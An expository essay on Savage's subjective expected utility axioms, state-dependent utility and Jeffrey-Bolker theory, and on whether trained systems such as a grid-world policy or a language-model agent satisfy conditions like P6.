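An analyst who knows which options a system prefers must still derive probabilities from those preferences. If a bread distributor would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if the weather is fair, he evidently thinks rain is more likely. But the analyst can't tell from this preference whether the distributor puts the chance of rain at 55 percent or 95 percent. Savage solved this problem with his sixth postulate, P6, which requires states that can be divided into pieces small enough for any comparison the agent makes. The analyst can then measure an event's probability by comparing the event with combinations of these pieces.

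### From bets to a single probability

The derivation starts with one prize. A bet on an event (a set of states) pays $100 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. If the agent likes the bet on E at least as much as the bet on F, then E is at least as probable as F for that agent. Another of Savage's postulates guarantees that a different prize would give the same answer. The result is a *comparative probability*, an ordering of events by likelihood, without numbers. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, explain that this ordering has four properties, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti had proposed as axioms in the 1930s:

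- The ordering is complete and transitive.
- No event is less probable than the impossible event.
- The certain event is more probable than the impossible event.
- If C overlaps with neither E nor F, then E is at least as probable as F exactly when "E or C" is at least as probable as "F or C".

Suppose the agent strictly prefers one act to another. P6 requires that, for any outcome, however good or bad, the states can be divided into finitely many pieces so that substituting that outcome into either act on any single piece doesn't change the preference. For bets, this implies what Gaifman and Liu label P6′: if E is more probable than F, the states can be divided into finitely many pieces so that E is still more probable than the union of F and any single piece.

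Suppose the distributor thinks rain is more likely than a strike at the flour mill. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. If, for every sequence, he thinks rain is more likely than "a strike, or exactly this sequence", the tosses provide the division that P6′ requires for this pair of events. If ten tosses are too coarse, twenty may be enough.

P6′ can't hold with a finite number of states. Let F be the impossible event. P6′ then requires that, for any event more probable than F, the states can be divided into pieces that are each less probable than that event. Suppose a single state *s* is more probable than F. One piece of the division contains *s*, so that piece is at least as probable as *s*, which contradicts the requirement. Each individual state must therefore be *null*, meaning no more probable than the impossible event. By the fourth of de Finetti's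 axioms, any finite set of null states is also null. The certain event is not null, so there must be infinitely many states and, as Suppes noted, infinitely many acts.

Savage needs events of equal probability to turn comparisons into a number. He splits an event B into two main parts, C and D, and a remainder G, which serves as a margin of error. Either main part together with G is at least as probable as the other. He then repeatedly moves part of G into C and D, each time moving a portion at least as probable as what he leaves behind, so the remainder's probability falls by at least half at every step.

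Savage proves by contradiction that the remainder becomes negligible, which isn't obvious when "shrinks by half" is defined without numbers. Suppose some event F has some likelihood but is never more probable than the remainder. Divide the states into *m* pieces, each no more probable than F. One piece is then no more probable than the latest remainder, two pieces together are no more probable than the remainder one step earlier, four are no more probable than the remainder two steps earlier, and so on. After enough steps, all *m* pieces together would be no more probable than the first remainder, which is impossible because they make up the certain event.

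Savage lets this process run forever. One half of B is everything that C ever receives, and the other is everything that D ever receives plus whatever is left of the remainder. The halves are equally probable, and repeated halving yields 2ⁿ equally probable parts for any *n*. Any probability that agrees with the agent's ordering must give each part 1/2ⁿ. If the distributor thinks rain is more probable than 716 of 1,024 such parts together but less probable than 717, his probability of rain lies between 0.6992 and 0.7002. Finer divisions narrow the range further, and only one number is consistent with all of them.

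This argument mostly uses a condition weaker than P6′, which is that for any event with some likelihood, the states can be divided into pieces that are each less probable than that event. This condition yields a unique probability that never reverses the agent's ordering, but that probability might assign the same number to two events even if the agent considers one more probable. P6′ prevents such ties because, if E is more probable than F, a piece with some likelihood can be added to F and the result will still be less probable than E.

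### Many probabilities or none

When there are too few states, most often many probabilities fit the ordering. If the only states are rain and fair weather, and the distributor thinks rain is more likely but doesn't rule out fair weather, then every probability of rain above 0.5 and below 1 agrees with his ordering. Gaifman and Liu note that ties are an exception. If he were indifferent between the two bets, the probability of rain would have to be exactly 0.5.

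Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, worked out how far a limited number of coin tosses can narrow the range. He assumes a finite set of standard events, such as the results of *n* tosses of a fair coin, and doesn't require other events to be divisible. An ordinary event such as rain then has a lower and an upper probability, given by the standard events just below and just above it in the agent's ordering. With *k* equally likely basic results, the two bounds differ by at most 1/*k*, which is 2⁻ⁿ for *n* tosses. If the distributor compares bets as though rain had a probability of 0.7, an observer could learn the following.

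| Tosses | Lower probability of rain | Upper probability of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.6992 | 0.7002 |
| 20 | 0.6999998 | 0.7000008 |

For most purposes, the range after ten tosses is as useful as an exact number. Suppes thought it wrong to ask for more decimal places than the standard events can provide.

An agent that maximizes expected utility in a world of two states violates Savage's P6 and is no worse off for it. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) call Savage's richness axioms "nonnecessary" because expected utility maximization doesn't imply them. Suppes (1974) proposed that an axiom is one of pure rationality only if it follows from the existence of the probabilities and utilities, which P6 does not.

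Fine gradations can also come from the options an agent has, rather than from the states. In his 1956 paper, Suppes described a shopper who can buy any rational number of pounds of grapes between zero and three, when the grapes may be green, ripe or rotten. Three states are too few for P6, but Suppes thought the shopper could satisfy all eleven of his own axioms with the help of a single fair toss. But those axioms don't guarantee a unique probability. An agent whose only acts are constant ones can satisfy them all, and its choices give no evidence about which state it expects.

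With five or more states, there may be no probability that agrees with the ranking of events. According to Snow (2005), *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, de Finetti conjectured in 1949 that his simple axioms guarantee a probability when there are finitely many states. Ten years later, Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found a counterexample. It ranks all 32 events that five states can form and includes the four judgments below, each of which implies an inequality in the states' probabilities, *p*₁ to *p*₅.

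| More probable | Less probable | Implied inequality |
|---|---|---|
| State 4 | State 1 or 3 | *p*₄ > *p*₁ + *p*₃ |
| State 2 or 3 | State 1 or 4 | *p*₂ + *p*₃ > *p*₁ + *p*₄ |
| State 1 or 5 | State 3 or 4 | *p*₁ + *p*₅ > *p*₃ + *p*₄ |
| State 1, 3 or 4 | State 2 or 5 | *p*₁ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ > *p*₂ + *p*₅ |

The left-hand sides and the right-hand sides both add up to 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ + 2*p*₃ + 2*p*₄ + *p*₅. This sum would have to be greater than itself, so no probability assignment satisfies all the inequalities.

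These judgments can belong to an ordering that satisfies all of de Finetti's axioms. To build one, we can assign the five states 9, 18, 16, 25 and 32 percent, in that order, and rank events by their totals. Exactly four pairs of non-overlapping events then tie, at 25, 34, 41 and 50 percent, and they are the four pairs in the table. We break each tie in the direction the table shows, and do the same when both events gain the same extra states. The ordering remains complete and transitive, and it still satisfies the axiom about adding a common event. The percentages never reverse any of the agent's judgments, but they can't account for its four preferences between events with equal totals.

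The agent's mistake is therefore slight, and it doesn't show in any single comparison. Snow illustrates it with $1 bets. Suppose that in each row the agent accepts a bet on the more probable event and rejects a bet on the other. The four accepted bets together pay $2 in states 1, 3 and 4 and $1 in states 2 and 5, and so do the four rejected bets. An agent that thinks the accepted set has better prospects has made a mistake somewhere, although Snow concedes that this is less dramatic than a sure loss. If the agent would pay a cent to exchange each rejected bet for the accepted one in its row, it would lose four cents in every state.

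P6 excludes such orderings. Once each of the five states contains thousands of nearly equal parts, the agent's comparisons imply a rough count of the parts in each state, and no set of counts satisfies all four rows. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that a finite supply of auxiliary events, such as coin tosses, would also exclude them. Dana Scott later found a condition that excludes them without adding any events. Without added events or an added condition, such orderings also exist for every larger finite set of states. Conder and Slinko (2004) conclude that comparative probability is a broader concept than probability.

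### Whether the two trained systems satisfy P6

The grid system fails this condition, because a reward hidden in one of two corners gives only two states. Its behavior also reveals very little about their probabilities. Suppose each attempt ends at the first corner the system reaches, the reward is the same in both, and the length of the path doesn't matter. A system that heads for the left corner then acts as if the probability that the reward is there is anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

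The system's only inputs are its 25 cells, so nobody can offer it a bet on finer details of the world around the grid, such as the exact motion of the air in the room. Since there are only 4²⁵ possible tables of moves, even an ideal training process that always found the best table could sort probabilities into only finitely many groups. A designer could retrain the system with a larger reward in one corner to see when it switches, but each round of training would produce a new policy. The choices would then come from many systems, which might not share one probability.

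A language-model agent seems to come much closer to satisfying P6, because anyone can describe a prize that depends on twenty coin tosses, or two hundred, and ask the model to compare it with a prize that depends on rain. But the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them, there are about 10^5,000,000. So P6 is strictly false if the events are only those that somebody can describe to the model. This matters little in practice, because twenty tosses already fix a probability to within one part in a million. It matters more whether the model's choices respond to differences in probability as small as those in the descriptions.

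An agent that ignores very small differences conflicts with Savage's other postulates. Suppose it is indifferent between no bet and a $100 bet on one particular sequence of forty tosses, and thinks all the sequences equally likely. That sequence is then null, and so is every other. The axioms imply that combining two null events gives another null event, so if we add the sequences one at a time, the event that the coin produces any sequence at all is null too. The agent should therefore be indifferent between $100 for certain and nothing. If it prefers the $100, as it surely would, its indifference isn't transitive, as a complete and transitive ordering requires it to be. Suppes's theorem of 1974 allows for this. One of the relations he defines ranks one event above another only when a standard event lies between them, and for this relation "neither ranks above the other" need not be transitive.

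A language model that answers with a single token has limited precision. Many models compute with a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which neighboring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a model computes the logits for "A" and "B" in this format and both fall in this range, they are either equal or differ by at least 0.0625. Unless they are equal, the model then chooses one of the options at least 51.6 percent of the time at temperature 1. Suppose each percentage point of probability added 1 to the difference between the logits. One extra sequence of twenty tosses would then add only about 0.0001, which is too small to represent in bfloat16 for logits in this range. Sampling answers instead of reading the logits doesn't help either, because distinguishing a 50.01 percent tendency from an even split takes about a hundred million answers.

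Position effects become a problem well before these limits are reached. They often determined the choice when Buchanan and Foster's portfolios were equally good, and the derivation from P6 depends on similarly close comparisons, between events that differ by a tiny piece. Song and colleagues' gambles don't isolate the response to probability, because the prizes and the chances changed together. A more direct test would fix the prize, present the options in both orders and add one toss at a time until the model's choices no longer reflected the difference.

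Reasoning could remove much of the difficulty when the prompt states the probabilities. A model that writes out the arithmetic, or uses a calculator, can compare 716/1,024 with 717/1,024 exactly, however coarse its logits are. But the prompt gives no probability for rain, so the model has to estimate one before it can compare rain with 716 of the 1,024 sequences. If its estimate is 0.70 in one answer and 0.65 in the next, the point where it switches between bets will move by about 50 sequences. Suppes suggested in 1974 that people construct a belief in response to a question rather than storing it in memory in fixed form, so that a different kind of question produces a different belief. If language models form their estimates this way, more tosses won't make the estimates any more precise.

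So P6 is at best approximately true of a language model, and even that is much better supported for stated odds than for the model's own judgments of likelihood. A researcher can also do without P6 and use less data. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that nobody observes Savage's full ordering, because it covers all acts. It starts instead from a finite set of choices among monetary payoffs and gives a condition that holds exactly when some probability and some utility function can explain them. The probability must give every state a positive chance, and the utility must rise with money at a rate that never increases. Passing this test shows that a probability exists, which was not true for the five-state agent, but a finite set of choices may still be consistent with a wide range of probabilities.

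### Savage's coin and the infinite unions

Savage expected objections to P6 and argued that the postulate is workable if the agent has a coin that it believes fair for any finite sequence of flips. However improbable an event is, any particular sequence of enough flips is less probable still. The coin also makes P6 look like a modest assumption, because the flips supply the divisions and nobody has to imagine dividing the weather into infinitely many parts. Suppes replied that an agent isn't irrational for lacking such a coin.

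The coin doesn't supply everything that Savage's proof uses. Savage also assumed that the events form a *σ-algebra*, which means that for any infinite sequence of events on the list, the event that at least one of them occurs, called their union, is on the list too. For instance, finite sequences of tosses can't produce an event with a probability of exactly one third, but an infinite union can. If the coin is tossed in pairs and pairs of two tails are ignored, the chance that the first remaining pair is two heads is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to one third. If the tossing stops after any fixed number of pairs, the sum is 1/4, 5/16, 21/64 or some later fraction, always less than one third. Savage used infinite unions in the same way to complete his halves. The assumption commits the agent to at least as many events as there are real numbers.

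Savage found this odd, since he didn't want to assume that the agent had any special competence with infinity, but he saw no way around it. Gaifman and Liu avoid the assumption by splitting an event into two main parts and a remainder, then splitting each main part in the same way, until there are 2ᵏ main parts and 2ᵏ − 1 remainders. They prove that all the remainders can shrink together, without being eliminated, until their total is very small compared with each main part. They then add that total to one of the main parts.

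The resulting parts are nearly equal, which is enough. Suppose there are four main parts with probabilities of 0.2495, 0.2498, 0.2499 and 0.2500, and the remainders add up to 0.0008. However the remainders are distributed among the parts, any two parts together are more probable than any single part, and any three are more probable than any two. Savage had already proved that a unique probability exists if there are divisions of this kind into arbitrarily many parts, and that portion of his proof doesn't use the assumption that events form a σ-algebra. Without that assumption, the result is only slightly weaker. In Savage's version, every event contains a part with exactly one third of its probability, or any other fraction, while in Gaifman and Liu's version it contains parts arbitrarily close to that fraction.

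Their result allows P6 to hold with a countable set of states and events, meaning one that an endless list could cover. They also describe how to build such a set from a finite one. They start with a finite number of states and a comparative ordering that some probability fits, split the states into smaller ones so that P6′ holds for one pair of events, then split again for each further pair that arises. Each split is meant to add a feature of the world that the original states left out. They can choose the splits so that no event has a probability of exactly one half, so P6′ doesn't require the agent to believe in a perfectly fair coin.

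This construction shows that a small set of states need not prevent Savage's theorem from applying to a limited system. It is less helpful for determining what a particular system believes. It can't start from the five-state ordering, because no probability fits that ordering. Where many probabilities fit, it could start from any of them. A system that merely treats the left corner as likelier than the right could be part of a larger system that gives the left corner a probability of 0.6, or of one that gives it 0.9. Both larger systems would satisfy P6, and nothing in the original policy favors either.

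### Better acts with the same expected utility

The full version of Savage's theorem treats every set of states as an event and every assignment of outcomes to states as an act. His axioms yield a probability that is *finitely additive*, meaning that the probability that one of finitely many non-overlapping events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. They don't guarantee *countable additivity*, the same property for infinite sequences of events, which most modern probability theory assumes. This drawback appears only when all the theorem's richness assumptions are in force. Liu's *Countable Additivity, Idealization, and Conceptual Realism* gives Savage's main mathematical reason for not requiring countable additivity. A finitely additive probability can extend the ordinary notion of length to every subset of a line, but a countably additive one can't.

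In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026), Shuo Li uses this to show that Savage's seven postulates can conflict with a preference for dominating acts, with proofs developed jointly with Jingni Yang. An act *strictly dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event that isn't null, and one would expect an agent to prefer it. Li and Yang prove that no preferences can satisfy both the postulates and this expectation when the set of states is countably infinite. For larger infinite sets, their proof needs an additional assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility, which the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. In both cases the outcomes must fill an interval of real numbers, such as all sums of money between $0 and $20.

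For example, let the state be a positive whole number. P6 makes every number null, so each has a probability of zero. One act pays $10 whatever the number is. A second act pays $10 plus a bonus of $1 divided by the number, so it pays $11 if the number is 1, $10.50 if it is 2, and so on. The second act is better in every state. Suppose the agent's utility equals the number of dollars it receives. The first thousand numbers together have a probability of zero, so bonuses on them add nothing to the expected utility. On all the other numbers, the bonus is less than a tenth of a cent. The bonus therefore adds less than a tenth of a cent to the expected utility. Repeating the argument with the first million numbers, the first billion, and so on shows that it adds less than any positive amount. The two acts therefore have the same expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between them.

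The argument is essentially the same for other utility functions. A utility function that rises with money can jump at only a countable number of amounts, so there is always some base payment near which small bonuses add little utility. The proof is harder for larger sets of states, where the null states can't all be put in a list. Li and Yang then have to find an event that isn't null but divides into a countable sequence of null pieces.

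Economists knew of similar cases. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997) traced both money pumps and indifference between an act and one that dominates it to the failure of countable additivity. Li claims that the theorem is more general because it covers every preference relation that satisfies Savage's axioms on the full domain, not just particular examples. But Li says that the result is not itself a money pump, and that turning the indifference into an actual loss would require further assumptions about trading.

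The example requires the bonus to take infinitely many values and approach zero. As Li notes, Peter Wakker proved in 1993 that strict dominance still holds for acts with only finitely many outcomes. This is because the improvement from one such act to another takes finitely many sizes, so at least one fixed improvement occurs with positive probability. Gaifman and Liu's theory avoids the problem because it assigns expected utilities only to acts with finitely many outcomes, and they argue that realistic decisions need no others.

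Countable additivity is the standard repair. If probabilities add up over infinite sequences, a sequence of null pieces can't make up an event with positive probability, and the bonus in the example can't disappear. Pawitan and Lee credit a version of this repair to Villegas, who in 1964 added a continuity condition that makes Savage's probability countably additive. Countable additivity rules out the example because no countably additive probability can give every whole number a probability of zero. But the agent then has probabilities only for the sets in a suitable σ-algebra, not for every set of states. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, notes that one could also block the construction by restricting the acts, the outcomes or the states, or by adding dominance as an axiom.

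Li thinks the full domain is worth defending for artificial general intelligence in particular, since a general agent should be able to evaluate all acts. That seems too strong for anything that receives its options as text. There are more sets of whole numbers than finite texts, so most events in Savage's full domain can't be described to a language model. Li's claim is more limited and doesn't depend on any physical system having such a domain. The argument that coherent agents avoid dominated options often appeals to Savage's axioms, but on the domain he assumed, those axioms let an agent choose the flat $10 over the same $10 with a bonus.

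## Options that pair every state with every outcome

Savage counts every assignment of outcomes to states as an act, so the agent must rank even acts that nobody could carry out. He introduced his theory with the example of a cook finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth, which is unbroken, may be good or rotten. The cook has three choices.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
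|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

These six outcomes and two states give 36 possible acts, and the cook has three of them. Six of the 36 are constant acts, which have the same outcome in both states. He has none of these, because no outcome appears in both columns. One is "a six-egg omelet, even if the egg is rotten". Gaifman and Liu (2015) point out in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this would take a miracle. The cook might be able to imagine one, but he would also have to weigh it on equal terms with things that can really happen.

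### How the proof uses constant acts

Savage's proof derives a probability and then a utility function. The first stage compares bets on events and needs only two constant acts, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. The second stage needs many more. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, Savage compares the omelet for certain, which is a constant act, with gambles between a better outcome and a worse one. His seven postulates don't state that every outcome has a constant act, but Peter Fishburn noticed in 1970 that the proof requires it. Fishburn also noticed that the outcomes possible in one state might not overlap with those possible in another, as in the omelet example.

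Savage also needed outcomes whose ranking doesn't change with the state. In his example, a woman must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before she knows where her friends will hold a picnic. She could own a bathing suit in any state, but the ranking of that outcome depends on the state, because she would rather have the suit if the picnic is near water and the racket if it is near a tennis court. Savage therefore used more specific outcomes, such as "a refreshing swim with friends". Their ranking is more stable, but a constant act would now have to provide the swim even at a picnic with no water nearby.

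An outcome described loosely enough to occur in every state may be worth more in some states than in others. Describing it fully makes its value more settled but limits the states in which it can occur. An analyst could try to avoid both problems by replacing each outcome with a sum of money, but the value of money may also vary between states. Gaifman and Liu object that this replacement gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, which is that it can be used to evaluate things other than money.

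### Many pairs of beliefs and desires

In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed and may recover within a year. Money would mean more to her if he recovered, because they could enjoy it together. For a premium of $10,000, she can buy insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her indifference implies that she puts his chance of recovery at 90 percent. But if a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, it implies that she puts the chance at 75 percent.

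The difficulty is general, because an agent's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state. Let *p* be the agent's probability and *u* its utility function. An analyst can pick any other probability *q* that gives every state a positive chance and define a new utility for each state *s*:

*u*ₛ(*x*) = (*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) *u*(*x*).

The products of probability and utility stay the same, and therefore so do all the choices. Suppose *p* gives each of two states a probability of 0.5. The analyst can change these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and compensate by multiplying the utilities by 0.625 in the first state and 2.5 in the second. An act with utilities of 10 and 4 then has utilities of 6.25 and 10. Its expected utility was 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, and it is still 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 7.

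Baccelli (2019) emphasizes in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that this is possible even for an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms and ranks every conceivable act. The axioms guarantee that one of the many probability-utility pairs has the same utility function in every state, but not that this pair describes the agent's real beliefs and desires. Savage's probability is unique only if the analyst assumes that a constant act has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, nobody could separate the agent's beliefs from its desires, even by observing all its choices.

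Which acts are constant can even be a matter of convention. Baccelli describes bets in two currencies, following an example by Mark Schervish and colleagues. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if an event occurs and half a euro if it doesn't, and an agent is indifferent between receiving $100 if the event occurs and $100 if it doesn't. An analyst who treats dollars as constant will infer that the event has a probability of one half. But the second bet is worth only 50 euros when it pays, so an analyst who treats euros as constant will infer a probability of one third.

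Savage admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Tsakas proposes adding a second uncertainty, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he took. Bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, or only if he doesn't, therefore reveal her beliefs without distortion from the changing value of money. Suppose her bets imply that the probability he got the drug is 2/3 if he recovers and 1/4 if he stays paralyzed. These average to 50 percent only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 60 percent, which implies a 40 percent chance of recovery on the placebo. The method still requires an assumption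 about what she cares about, but one that is easier to defend than the original.

Another approach, which Jacques Drèze began in 1961, uses an agent's power to influence the state. Baccelli proves that choices can reveal beliefs fully if the agent can shift the probabilities in at least as many independent ways as there are states. Baccelli assumes that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on the act that produced it. Many trained systems influence their surroundings, but the approach doesn't help with facts settled before they acted, such as where a designer hid a reward.

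### Reachable pairings and impossible questions

The grid system can produce very few of the possible pairings of states and outcomes. If a reward lies in one of two corners and each attempt ends at the first corner the system reaches, there are five outcomes: the system finds the reward on the left, finds it on the right, reaches an empty left corner, reaches an empty right corner, or never reaches a corner. Assigning one of these outcomes to each of the two states gives 25 possible acts, and the system can carry out three of them. Only one of the three, never reaching a corner, is a constant act. Treating both kinds of success as a single outcome doesn't add another constant act, because no path leads to the reward in both states.

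If the system heads left, an observer can't tell whether it treats the left corner as more likely to hold the reward or treats a reward there as more valuable. If the observer assumes that the system values a reward equally in either corner, the probability it assigns to the left corner is between 0.5 and 1. Without this assumption, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits. The observer can't use the reward function to decide between the two explanations, because the policy's preferences may not match it.

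A language model seems to avoid the problem because anyone can ask it about an impossible act. It will readily answer whether it prefers a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg to a five-egg omelet and a clean saucer. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, gives a reason to want such answers, arguing that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Several methods that Tsakas surveys ask people to imagine choosing under probabilities that an analyst stipulates, and he considers these methods cumbersome. A language model could answer thousands of such questions cheaply.

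But an answer about an impossible act can't be checked against behavior. If a model says it would release a software update despite a 5 percent chance of an outage, a researcher can give it the controls in a test environment and watch whether it does. Nobody can run such a test for the rotten egg, so the answer is at most indirect evidence. If a model's answers about possible acts predicted its behavior well, and its answers about impossible acts fitted the same pattern, the latter might help to choose among the pairs of beliefs and desires that the former leave open. The first condition is doubtful, since studies have found gaps between the preferences that models state and those that their actions imply.

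The model might also evaluate a different state from the one in Savage's act. When a prompt promises a good omelet from a rotten egg, the model may respond as if the cook had a spare egg or the sixth egg was fine after all. A researcher could test for this by asking the model, within the same scenario, how likely the egg is to be rotten. If the probability falls when the prompt promises the omelet, the model's evaluation doesn't show how it ranks the impossible act. Until models pass tests like this, such evaluations are better evidence of how a model responds to descriptions than of what it would do.

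### Replacing all the constant acts with two

Gaifman and Liu's repair keeps Savage's states and acts but needs only two constant acts that the agent doesn't consider equally good. They assign the worse one, the status quo, a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. The first stage of Savage's derivation then yields probabilities. To find the utility of a six-egg omelet, they compare two acts, neither of which produces the omelet from a bad egg. One yields the omelet if the egg is good and the status quo otherwise. The other yields the better constant outcome if some event B occurs and the status quo otherwise. They choose B so that the agent is indifferent between the two acts. If the egg has a 0.8 probability of being good and B has a probability of 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

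This method mainly covers acts with finitely many outcomes, which Gaifman and Liu consider sufficient, though the 2015 paper extends it to some acts with infinitely many. A larger drawback, at least in the 2015 version, is that utility depends on both the outcome and the event in which it occurs. Two acts can therefore yield the same outcomes with the same probabilities and still differ in value.

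The method also doesn't separate belief from desire any better than Savage's. All the probabilities come from bets between the two constant outcomes, so they are correct only if the difference in value between these outcomes is the same in every state. The agent must still satisfy P6, which requires endlessly divisible states. The grid system fails both requirements because it has few states and only one constant act. A language-model agent might do better with a pair of outcomes such as passing or failing a test unrelated to the states, but somebody would have to show that the states don't affect how much passing matters to it.

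### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division into acts, states and outcomes altogether in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent ranks propositions, and probability and utility both apply to them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which can come true with or without a cramp. If A can come true in exactly two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other, then

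U(A) = (P(A₁)U(A₁) + P(A₂)U(A₂)) / (P(A₁) + P(A₂)).

If one swim in ten leads to a cramp, and a swim is worth −20 with a cramp and 10 without one, then a swim is worth 7 on average.

The two cases keep the probabilities that the agent actually gives them. In Savage's theory, an agent must also evaluate arbitrary combinations, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin can't affect the weather. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't need these combinations. The cook considers the proposition "the egg is rotten and I use it in a good six-egg omelet" impossible, so it has no place in the ranking.

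The theorem assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. It also has two special axioms:

- Averaging: if the agent prefers A to B and they exclude each other, it ranks "A or B" below A and above B. If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
- Impartiality: the result of a certain test for equal probability doesn't depend on which third proposition the analyst uses.

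To test whether A and B are equally probable, suppose both have utility 0, C has utility 1, and no two of the three can be true together. The formula gives "A or C" a utility of P(C)/(P(A) + P(C)) and "B or C" a utility of P(C)/(P(B) + P(C)). If C has nonzero probability, these utilities are equal exactly when A and B are equally probable. Bolker shows in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging alone is not enough, because it allows rankings that no probability and utility could produce.

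The theorem also requires an *atomless* set of propositions, meaning that every possible proposition divides into more specific ones. The swim divides into swims with and without a cramp, the swim with a cramp into cases where the swimmer drowns and cases where she doesn't, and so on forever. The set must also be complete, so joining any of its propositions with "or", even infinitely many, gives another proposition in the set. The theory therefore drops the impossible acts but still requires endless divisibility, much like P6. It has no final outcomes, since every proposition's utility depends on the probabilities of more specific ones.

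The resulting probabilities and utilities are also less definite than Savage's. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0. For a suitable number *c*, the following pair produces the same ranking as P and U:

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + *c*U(A)) and U′(A) = U(A)/(1 + *c*U(A)).

The number *c* must be small enough that 1 + *c*U(A) is positive for every proposition A. The table uses *c* = 0.5.

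| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair weather | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rain | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

The agent's ranking doesn't show whether it considers fair weather as likely as rain or three times as likely. The test for equal probability doesn't help, because it applies only to propositions that the agent considers equally good. Savage's theory without state-independent utility leaves even more freedom, since any probability that rules nothing out will fit. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows only a limited family of probabilities, and just one if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The essay *probability is real and value is complex* treats this freedom as an advantage, because people's beliefs and values also seem hard to separate completely.

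Language models suit this theory better than Savage's in one respect. The options in *Utility Engineering* were propositions, such as "You receive a kayak", rather than acts. Researchers could therefore test averaging directly by checking whether a model ranks "A or B" between A and B. They would have to word the prompt carefully, because a reader may take "you receive a kayak or a bicycle" to mean that the recipient gets to choose, which would be at least as good as the better of the two. But the theory requires an atomless set of propositions, which a finite set of prompts can't contain. The grid system is further from meeting this requirement, because its inputs are cells and it ranks no propositions.

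### The case for subjective naturalism

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a way to represent agents that are part of the world they reason about. Subjective naturalism has two requirements. The first, richness, is that the model should include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about itself. This is a different sense of richness from the one in representation theorems. The second requirement, austerity, is that the model should include only what the agent thinks is possible.

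According to the post, Savage's theory has two problems. It treats acts and states as separate kinds of things, so it has no proposition such as "I will choose this act" to which the agent could assign a probability. It also requires the agent to rank acts it considers impossible, such as controlling a nuclear attack with a coin toss. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, propositions about the agent's own choices belong to the same set as propositions about rain, and the ranking excludes impossible combinations.

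One commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if we stretch the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence", but suspected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory demands more because the agent must rank a much more structured set of objects. This seems right about the requirement that the set of propositions be atomless, which fits awkwardly with austerity. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that entertains only a few hundred propositions, because an atomless set contains infinitely many. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) addresses part of this problem by adding an operation that refines an agent's limited representation of a decision. But the agent's complete representation in that paper is still an atomless set of all conceivable propositions.

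Another commenter wanted to describe agents that begin with incomplete or cyclic preferences and later change themselves to become consistent, but the standard theory assumes complete and consistent preferences. The post's defenders replied that the theory could keep propositions as the objects of preference and weaken the axioms, and pointed to Richard Bradley's work on incomplete attitudes. They didn't know of similar work on cycles outside research on combining several people's preferences.

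Austerity also makes it harder to reason about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. If an agent is certain that it won't take an option, a strict version of austerity excludes that option from the model. The defenders replied that much counterfactual reasoning is really about the future. An agent that enters room A and learns that the money was in room B may say it should have chosen B, but the useful lesson is which room to choose next time. They conceded that this doesn't account for every use of counterfactuals.

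A third dispute concerned the word "today". A commenter described an agent that loses its memory each night while an experimenter moves money between envelopes according to the agent's earlier choices. The commenter argued that no probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" would lead this agent to act sensibly. The defenders replied that "today" first needs a precise meaning in the model, and the two sides disagreed about whether this was possible.

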